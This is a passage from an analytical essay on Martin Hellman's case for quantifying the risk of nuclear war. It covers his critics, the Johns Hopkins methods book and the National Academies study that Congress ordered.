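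Hellman calls the low pass 99.9% safe, meaning that one in a thousand kills the pilot. Over 100 passes, the chance of death is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10%, yet the pilot's fear gives way to confidence. Hellman writes that this confidence "is really complacency", and he sees the same complacency in people who treat the long absence of a world war as proof that deterrence works.

A pilot's confidence after 100 safe passes is partly reasonable, because with a 5% risk on each pass, the chance of surviving all of them would be less than 1%. But a clean record does little to distinguish one low risk from another, and the same is true of a record of years without nuclear war.

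Deterrence also depends on conditions that may not hold. Hellman asks what would happen if Russia felt provoked into an attack that the West saw as unprovoked. He compares this to 1914, when Austria and Serbia each thought its own position was reasonable and their alliances spread the war. In 2008 he argued that NATO should understand the risk of admitting Georgia, not that it should keep Georgia out.

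The belief Hellman attacks has serious defenders. In 2009 Newsweek quoted the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who found it striking that no nuclear states had fought a war in the 64 years since Hiroshima. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *How confident should a nuclear optimist be* contains Hellman's reply. India and Pakistan are an awkward case for Waltz because they fought in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

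Psychologists have found that overconfidence is common. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, McDermott (2026) includes it among the biases that affect nuclear decisions, along with the illusion of validity, or trusting a judgment more than the evidence warrants. She is especially worried about authoritarian leaders, whom institutions do less to restrain. This supports the view that leaders misjudge risks, but Hellman makes the more specific claim that years of success make them more careless. His best historical example concerns forgetfulness. In 1959 President Eisenhower compared the planned American missiles in Turkey to a possible Soviet deployment in Cuba, which he said the United States might have to meet with force. On the first day of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy said the Soviet deployment was as if America had put missiles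 in Turkey, and an adviser had to remind him that it had.

### Small steps in both directions

Hellman thinks nuclear war seems impossible to most people because they imagine a single leap from ordinary life to the end of civilization. His diagram of world states shows many small steps instead. He drew it for the gliding essay, developed it in 2011 and updated it in 2022.

A large circle represents the world as people have known it since deterrence began. It contains many smaller states, some calm and some tense, connected by arrows. The nuclear threshold is on one side, and beyond it are the states that follow the use of a nuclear weapon. An arrow leads back from limited use, since the world could recover, but none leads back from full-scale war. No arrow runs directly from the calm states to the threshold, so people are right that war could not come directly from the conditions they usually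 live in.

A series of steps brought the world to the edge of nuclear war in 1962. The United States opposed Castro, refused to treat the Soviet Union as a military equal, backed the Bay of Pigs invasion and put missiles in Turkey. The two powers confronted each other over Berlin, and Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba. Hellman argues that none of these steps looked very risky to the people who took them.

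Safety is on the other side of the circle, and it also looks unreachable from the middle. Hellman compares reaching it to abolishing American slavery. In the 1830s mobs attacked abolitionists in Boston, Illinois and Philadelphia, and few people could have imagined that slavery would end within thirty years. He reads the riots as a sign of progress, because in 1787 there had been no movement significant enough to provoke them. The example is less encouraging than he suggests, since slavery ended through a civil war.

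Hellman does not start with disarmament because, from the middle of the circle, opponents can easily dismiss abolition as a fantasy. He also thought in 2008 that too explicit a road map would be counterproductive. He would begin by learning from foreign policy mistakes and asking why most Ukrainians in a 2022 poll gave the United States some of the blame for the war. If other countries reciprocated, larger steps would become possible. The next threshold is his goal of 1,000 warheads. Hellman thinks that number would still deter, because Kennedy held back from attacking Cuba for fear that even a few surviving missiles could destroy Miami or Washington. The final state, beyond that threshold, is acceptable risk.

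Hellman (2014), in *Thinking More Clearly About Nuclear Weapons*, also argues for acting early, because disaster is ten times less likely if dangerous confrontations come once a century instead of once a decade. Acting early has practical advantages, since governments have more time before a crisis than during it, and avoiding one quarrel can close off several routes to war at once. It has no mathematical advantage over acting late, because the probabilities of the steps leading to war are multiplied together, and halving any one of them halves the result.

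Warhead numbers are a poor measure of progress along this path. Hellman calculated that by 2022 the world had gone 40% of the way from the peak of the arms race to 1,000 warheads, measured by equal proportional cuts, or 83%, measured by warheads removed. Yet he also believed that the war in Ukraine had made that year far more dangerous than the ones before it. He acknowledges this discrepancy and takes it as evidence that disarmament alone would not bring safety. One could therefore infer little about the risk from reaching 1,000 warheads unless the politics had changed as well. He also requires that the world be unable to slip back from the final state, which is hard to guarantee while people know how to build the weapons.

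### Luck or safeguards?

Hellman emphasizes what went wrong in each near miss, while the French strategist Bruno Tertrais emphasizes what stopped it. In *"On the brink"—really?*, Tertrais (2017) examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents since 1945. He concluded that the people in charge had, with rare exceptions, been careful, that none of the incidents came very close to nuclear war, and that luck does not explain the outcome. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, argues that nuclear war is unlikely because everyone knows how terrible it would be, which is a reason to expect such care.

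This objection is serious because if all 49 incidents stopped short of war, the later steps in the chain may be much harder to pass than the early ones. But this count has the same weakness as the count of peaceful years. Even if the incidents were independent and equally dangerous, a record of no wars in 49 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of up to about 6% that the next one ends in war. At the rate of incidents in Tertrais's list, that would be roughly 4% a year. Tertrais's case therefore has to rest on the details of the incidents, which historians dispute. Robert Gates, a former defense secretary, called the 1983 NATO exercise Able Archer potentially one of the most dangerous episodes of the Cold War, while the Harvard scholar Mark Kramer calls the danger a myth.

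Hellman accepts that fear of nuclear weapons has probably made leaders more cautious and crises rarer, but he argues that too much still depends on chance, including which officers hold which posts. He also counts it as luck that the Bay of Pigs had taught Kennedy to distrust his military advisers before the missile crisis. That example is weak, because learning from failure is a large part of caution. The officers' postings are a better example, because nobody put Jackson in Kosovo as a safeguard against Clark.

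Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist in Paris who advised Hellman on the 2022 report, has developed this argument furthest. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), which he co-wrote, found that individuals had several times prevented disaster by disobeying protocol, which would mean the official safeguards had failed. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas (2017) disputes the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically produce fear and that fear produces restraint. He uses French records to show how a government can come away from the Cuban crisis overconfident. Kennedy's conduct also raises doubts about restraint. In *The Danger of False Peril*, Stigler (2016) is wary of exaggerated threats but finds it sobering that Kennedy would begin a confrontation while putting the odds of war at one in three or worse.

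The best way to decide between the two readings of an incident is to ask whether whatever stopped it would be there next time. In November 1979 someone loaded exercise tapes into an American warning computer, and officers told the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. A minute before he planned to call the president, he learned that other warning systems had detected nothing. Independent sensors exist to catch such false alarms, so the episode supports Tertrais, although the margin was alarmingly thin. Ketov's story of a signaling officer stuck in a stairway, if true, supports Pelopidas, because no one could rely on that happening again.

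Two other submarines from the same brigade, B-36 and B-130, also surfaced under American pressure, and the commanders' draft report describes a torpedo attack on B-36 that missed. Neither boat used its nuclear torpedo, though Arkhipov was not aboard either one, which suggests that the captains' restraint did not depend entirely on him. Three boats are too few to settle the matter, and the National Security Archive expects more details only when Russia declassifies its records of the operation.

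Researchers would learn more from data on how many incidents began, how far each went, and which barrier stopped it than from better accounts of individual incidents. Tertrais would be right if nearly all of them stopped at the first or second barrier, with several left, and Hellman would be right if many reached the last one. The known cases are a poor sample. *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that countries other than the United States release fewer records, and that Scott Sagan, who searched the American archives, thought he had found only a small fraction of the incidents. The missing incidents would not necessarily support Hellman, since they too stopped short of war. That would depend on how close they came, and a full set of war game results would help to show what might have happened if they had gone further.

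## Who has backed independent risk studies, and what have they produced?

Seven prominent people endorsed Hellman's call for risk studies in 2008. Since then, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory has published a book on how to assess the risk of nuclear war, and the National Academies have reviewed the available methods for Congress. Neither institution has produced its own estimate of the risk.

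### The 2008 statement

Hellman described the statement in a 2008 newsletter of the American Physical Society's Forum on International Physics. Besides the risk analyses, the signers wanted scientists to warn the public and start looking for solutions if the results showed an unacceptable risk. The seven were:

- Kenneth Arrow, a Stanford economist and Nobel laureate
- Martin Perl, a Stanford physicist and Nobel laureate
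- Donald Kennedy, a former president of Stanford
- William Kays, a former dean of engineering at Stanford
- Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency and deputy director of the CIA
- Richard Garwin, a physicist who helped to design the first hydrogen bomb
- James Bidzos, a computer security executive

The mix of backgrounds mattered because critics could not easily dismiss Inman or Garwin as ignorant of national security. But four of the seven came from Hellman's own university, and all seven had made their careers in the United States, so the group was much narrower than the international community it addressed.

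In an article for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, Hellman explained his strategy of seeking a risk study. People have a right to know the risk from a nuclear power plant near their homes and to object if it is too high, and he thought they should have the same right with nuclear deterrence. He argued that opponents could not call a study dangerous, because it would not change any weapons. He also hoped that a high estimate would keep people working on the problem. When the Cold War ended, he was horrified that public concern disappeared after a partial success. If a study found the risk to be a thousand times too high, nobody could think that one treaty had solved the problem.

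A low estimate would have the opposite effect and might weaken support for precautions that were keeping the risk low. Scouras, in *Reflections*, his closing chapter to the Johns Hopkins book, also considers the argument that a study could do harm. On this argument, governments are better off not knowing the risk, because a high figure could undermine deterrence when no practical alternative exists. He calls this position "not irrational" but thinks governments could respond by looking for a safer form of deterrence.

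### Perry and Cerf

The seven signers asked for a study without endorsing Hellman's numbers. William Perry did agree with the estimate of 1% a year, as Hellman reported in 2022 with Perry's permission.

Perry's background gives his agreement some weight, but experience with nuclear weapons doesn't necessarily make someone good at estimating such risks. Scouras's *Framing the Questions* reports that in 2004 Perry put the odds that terrorists would detonate a nuclear bomb within a decade at 50–50. In 2007 Garwin put the risk of such an attack on an American or European city at 10% to 20% a year. Neither attack happened, though at Garwin's rates the chance of ten years without one was 11% to 35%. This doesn't prove either man wrong, but it is a reason not to treat Perry's agreement as confirmation of Hellman's figure.

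Hellman and Vinton Cerf, one of the main designers of the internet, wrote a two-part article on nuclear risk for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 2021. Cerf argued for a qualitative approach to making the case, and Hellman for a quantitative one. Hellman agrees that most people relate better to a qualitative account, but he wants numbers to answer those who say the danger is just a matter of opinion.

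Numbers are a weak answer to that charge when they also depend on opinion, as Hellman's estimate of the chance that a crisis would end in war largely does. But a qualitative account cannot show whether the risk is 0.01% or 1% a year, and Hellman's argument for a baseline depends on that difference. His approach is probably better for deciding what to do, though Cerf's is probably better for getting people's attention.

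### Approaches to professional bodies

Hellman told Stanford Magazine that he aimed his call for risk studies at anyone with the money and staff to do them, including government agencies, universities and scientific societies. Tau Beta Pi published his 2008 paper in its magazine, and the American Physical Society's forum printed his article about the statement. The Federation of American Scientists made him a fellow.

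None of this is institutional endorsement. An editor can print an article without the society agreeing with it, and an organization can support a fellow's work without endorsing his conclusions. No scientific or engineering society appears to have passed a formal resolution in favor of the studies.

In 2011, Hellman took a more direct route, through Congress, when he proposed a National Academies study. He chose the Academies because the government often turned to them for impartial advice.

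### The Johns Hopkins study

Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, traces the Johns Hopkins book to conversations with Hellman that began in June 2008. Scouras was then chief scientist of an office in the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction. He and Hellman came to suspect that neither scientists and engineers nor security and risk specialists were fully ready for the study Hellman wanted, so Scouras decided to ask first whether anyone could assess the risk at all. He took the idea with him when he moved to the Applied Physics Laboratory, which initially paid for the work from its own research funds.

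The contributors examined four ways of estimating how likely deterrence is to fail:

| Method | Author | What it can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical case study | Andrew Bennett, a political scientist | Find the routes by which past crises came close to nuclear use | Unlikely to give a clear numerical estimate |
| Expert elicitation | Jane Booker, a statistician | Collect judgments where data are scarce and limit the biases in them | Cannot supply knowledge that the experts lack |
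| Probabilistic risk analysis | Hellman | Divide the path to war into steps and estimate each one | Works better for machines than for human decisions |
| Complex systems theory | Edward Toton, a physicist, and Scouras | Look for failures that arise when parts of a system interact | Nobody seems to have built an adequate model of deterrence |

Scouras concludes in *Reflections* that no single method is enough and that researchers will have to combine several. He calls probabilistic risk analysis "not (yet) ready for prime time" for this problem. As a warning, he cites the Department of Homeland Security's attempt to apply it to bioterrorism, which reviewers for the National Academies criticized as fundamentally flawed. But he thinks the method is useful even without reliable numbers, because analysts have to define each outcome and write down the steps leading to it, so experts can see where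 they disagree.

Hellman also calls for deeper research in his chapter, but he thinks his simple estimate of 1% a year is good enough to show that relying on deterrence indefinitely is too dangerous. Scouras is more skeptical of simple estimates. His main example is a 2005 survey in which Senator Richard Lugar's office asked 79 experts for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The answers ranged from 0 to 100%, but other writers have repeated the 29% average without mentioning the disagreement.

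Scouras recommends splitting the problem into parts that different experts can judge, and he warns analysts against treating their own judgments as data. This criticism could apply to Hellman, who chose the most important numbers in his estimate himself. But he accepts the remedy and proposes formal expert elicitation for both the rate of major crises and the chance that one ends in war.

The method in Toton and Scouras's chapter gives a reason to doubt Hellman's division of the path to war into accident chains. A complex system can behave in ways nobody could predict from its parts, so a list of chains may omit an important one. For example, two safeguards might each work well alone but fail together in a crisis. Missing chains can only add to the total risk, so this objection does not show that Hellman's estimate is too high. It is a stronger objection to using his method to decide which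 dangers to fix first.

Scouras also disagrees with Hellman's decision to leave out the consequences of war. Nuclear wars could kill anywhere from 10,000 people to more than a billion, and Scouras thinks policy should distinguish between them. Hellman's shortcut works for judging whether the risk of a full-scale war is acceptable, but it would not help a government choose between a policy that made small nuclear wars more likely and one that made large ones more likely.

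Hellman and Scouras also disagree about the distant future. In 2022 Hellman wrote that nuclear war is inevitable on the world's current path, because even a small annual risk adds up over time. Scouras distrusts projections beyond about a decade, because the world changes too quickly to assume that the risk will never fall. The arithmetic supports him, since a risk that started at 1% a year and halved every decade would add up to only about an 18% chance of war over all future time. Hellman would probably accept this, because he says war is inevitable only if nations do not fundamentally change their approach, and he recommends repeatedly halving the risk.

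Hellman and Scouras also draw different lessons about small arsenals from the Cuban missile crisis. Hellman emphasizes that Kennedy held back because he feared a few surviving missiles. Scouras accepts that example but adds that American nuclear superiority helped persuade the Soviets to put missiles in Cuba, and later to remove them. In 1969, Mao Zedong had little confidence that China's small arsenal would deter a Soviet attack. These cases show the danger of having far fewer weapons than an opponent, but they are weaker evidence against Hellman's goal of 1,000 warheads worldwide, which would require all the large arsenals to shrink.

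### The study Congress ordered

In section 1674 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, Congress directed the Defense Department to commission a study from the National Academies. Scouras, who served on the committee, writes that Hellman's proposal "ultimately led to" the study. He was in a good position to know, but he was also Hellman's collaborator and doesn't explain how the proposal reached Congress.

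Hellman sent the committee his comments in September 2020. He urged it to answer three questions:

1. How great are the risks of nuclear terrorism and nuclear war?
2. What level of risk is acceptable, and are the present risks below it?
3. If either risk is too high, how can it be reduced?

To keep the work manageable, he suggested that the committee estimate only the annualized probability of a full-scale nuclear war, and only to the nearest power of ten. He argued that even 0.1% a year would be too high, since it adds up to almost a 10% chance of war over a century.

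Congress had ordered a different kind of study. The committee's first report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), covers methods of analysis and the assumptions behind American strategy. The committee explains that its instructions did not require it to estimate the risk, and it therefore answered none of Hellman's questions. It left the question of how much risk is acceptable to decision makers, whose attitudes to risk differ, and treated policy choices as outside its task.

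The committee reached three overall conclusions:

- Nuclear war and nuclear terrorism are so rare that there is little direct evidence about their probability.
- Many different scenarios could lead to them, and the risk often depends on what people believe and intend.
- Different methods suit different questions.

The committee identified seven kinds of scenario for nuclear war, including deliberate attacks, escalation, accidents, unauthorized use and false information. Hellman's 2008 calculation covered only one way deterrence could fail, a crisis like the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, so a full analysis would have to cover much more.

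Hellman also briefed the National Academies committee on his simpler method. He started with a risk of 1% a day, which is clearly too high because the world would have less than a 3% chance of getting through a year. He then took one in a million a year as clearly too low, and moved the two limits toward each other by powers of ten until he could no longer easily rule out what remained. The committee wrote that this approach "merits further investigation" but had not been widely tested, and warned that it has the usual problems of expert judgment. These comments were not an endorsement of Hellman's figure of 1% a year.

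The National Academies committee's account of past research gives Hellman better support. It found no clearly defined government-wide program for assessing the risks of nuclear war, at least in unclassified sources. American analysts had spent decades calculating how many weapons would survive a first strike, but the committee knew of no assessment of how much the missile deployments NATO approved in 1979 might change the risk of war. The government does set a numerical limit for warhead accidents. If the explosive in an American warhead goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. A warhead is much easier to analyze than a crisis, but the contrast fits Hellman's complaint that nobody has measured the larger danger.

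### Would a rough estimate be useful?

The National Academies committee called the policy relevance of an overall risk analysis "unclear" because the uncertainties are so large. It saw more value in narrower questions, such as how reliable a country's nuclear stockpile is. Hellman thinks an estimate spanning a factor of 100 could still guide policy. Scouras argues in his book that even a very wide range would be informative, since it would undermine the confidence of people who assume the risk is low.

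Hellman and Scouras have the better argument. Suppose a study could show only that the risk lies between 0.01% and 1% a year, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The average would be about 0.2% a year, 20 times the low end, because the higher values pull it up. A government that considered 0.2% unacceptable would have a reason to act without waiting for a more precise estimate. But even the ends of the range are hard to justify, and the committee was right to worry about that.

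The committee also suggested that relative risks may be more useful to decision makers than absolute ones. But it acknowledged that analysts generally need an absolute figure to calculate relative ones, which supports Hellman's demand for a baseline. They don't always need one, since a safeguard that halves the chance of a false alarm leading to war halves the risk from false alarms, whatever that risk is. But a government choosing between that safeguard and one against escalation would need to know how much each danger contributes to the total risk.

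### The second phase

In the second phase, the committee examined the government's methods for assessing nuclear risks and how officials use the results in strategy and policy. As in the first phase, Congress did not ask for a risk estimate. The National Academies released a short public version of the restricted report in 2023 and an expanded one, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism*, in 2024.

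The expanded version says that a reliable analysis must in principle describe every way the present situation could lead to the outcomes of concern. No analysis of nuclear war is likely to meet that standard. Scouras suggests aiming for a lower bound instead, as Hellman did in 2008. The expanded version also quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable", which is close to Hellman's own explanation of why people dismiss the danger.

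### Who could make the estimate?

Hellman had hoped the National Academies would do the risk analysis, but Scouras thinks they are not well suited to it. Scouras would commission several independent studies from research centers that work for the government, so that nobody could treat a single result as settled. He suggests $10 million as a reasonable cost for a comprehensive assessment.

He blames the lack of such a study mainly on the way government works. No agency is responsible for estimating the risk that deterrence will fail, and $10 million is a large sum for many agencies' research budgets. Officials could face criticism for going beyond their duties but not for doing nothing. Political leaders may also prefer their own intuition to an analysis whose results they cannot control.

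Scouras's proposal might not give Hellman the independence he wanted. The Applied Physics Laboratory is itself the kind of center that Scouras recommends, and such centers depend heavily on Defense Department money. The department also paid for the National Academies study. Critics could suspect the researchers of adjusting their results to please the department, though the funding doesn't mean they would. Scouras also proposes smaller studies that would be easier to keep independent of the department, since foundations could fund them or academics could do them without outside money.
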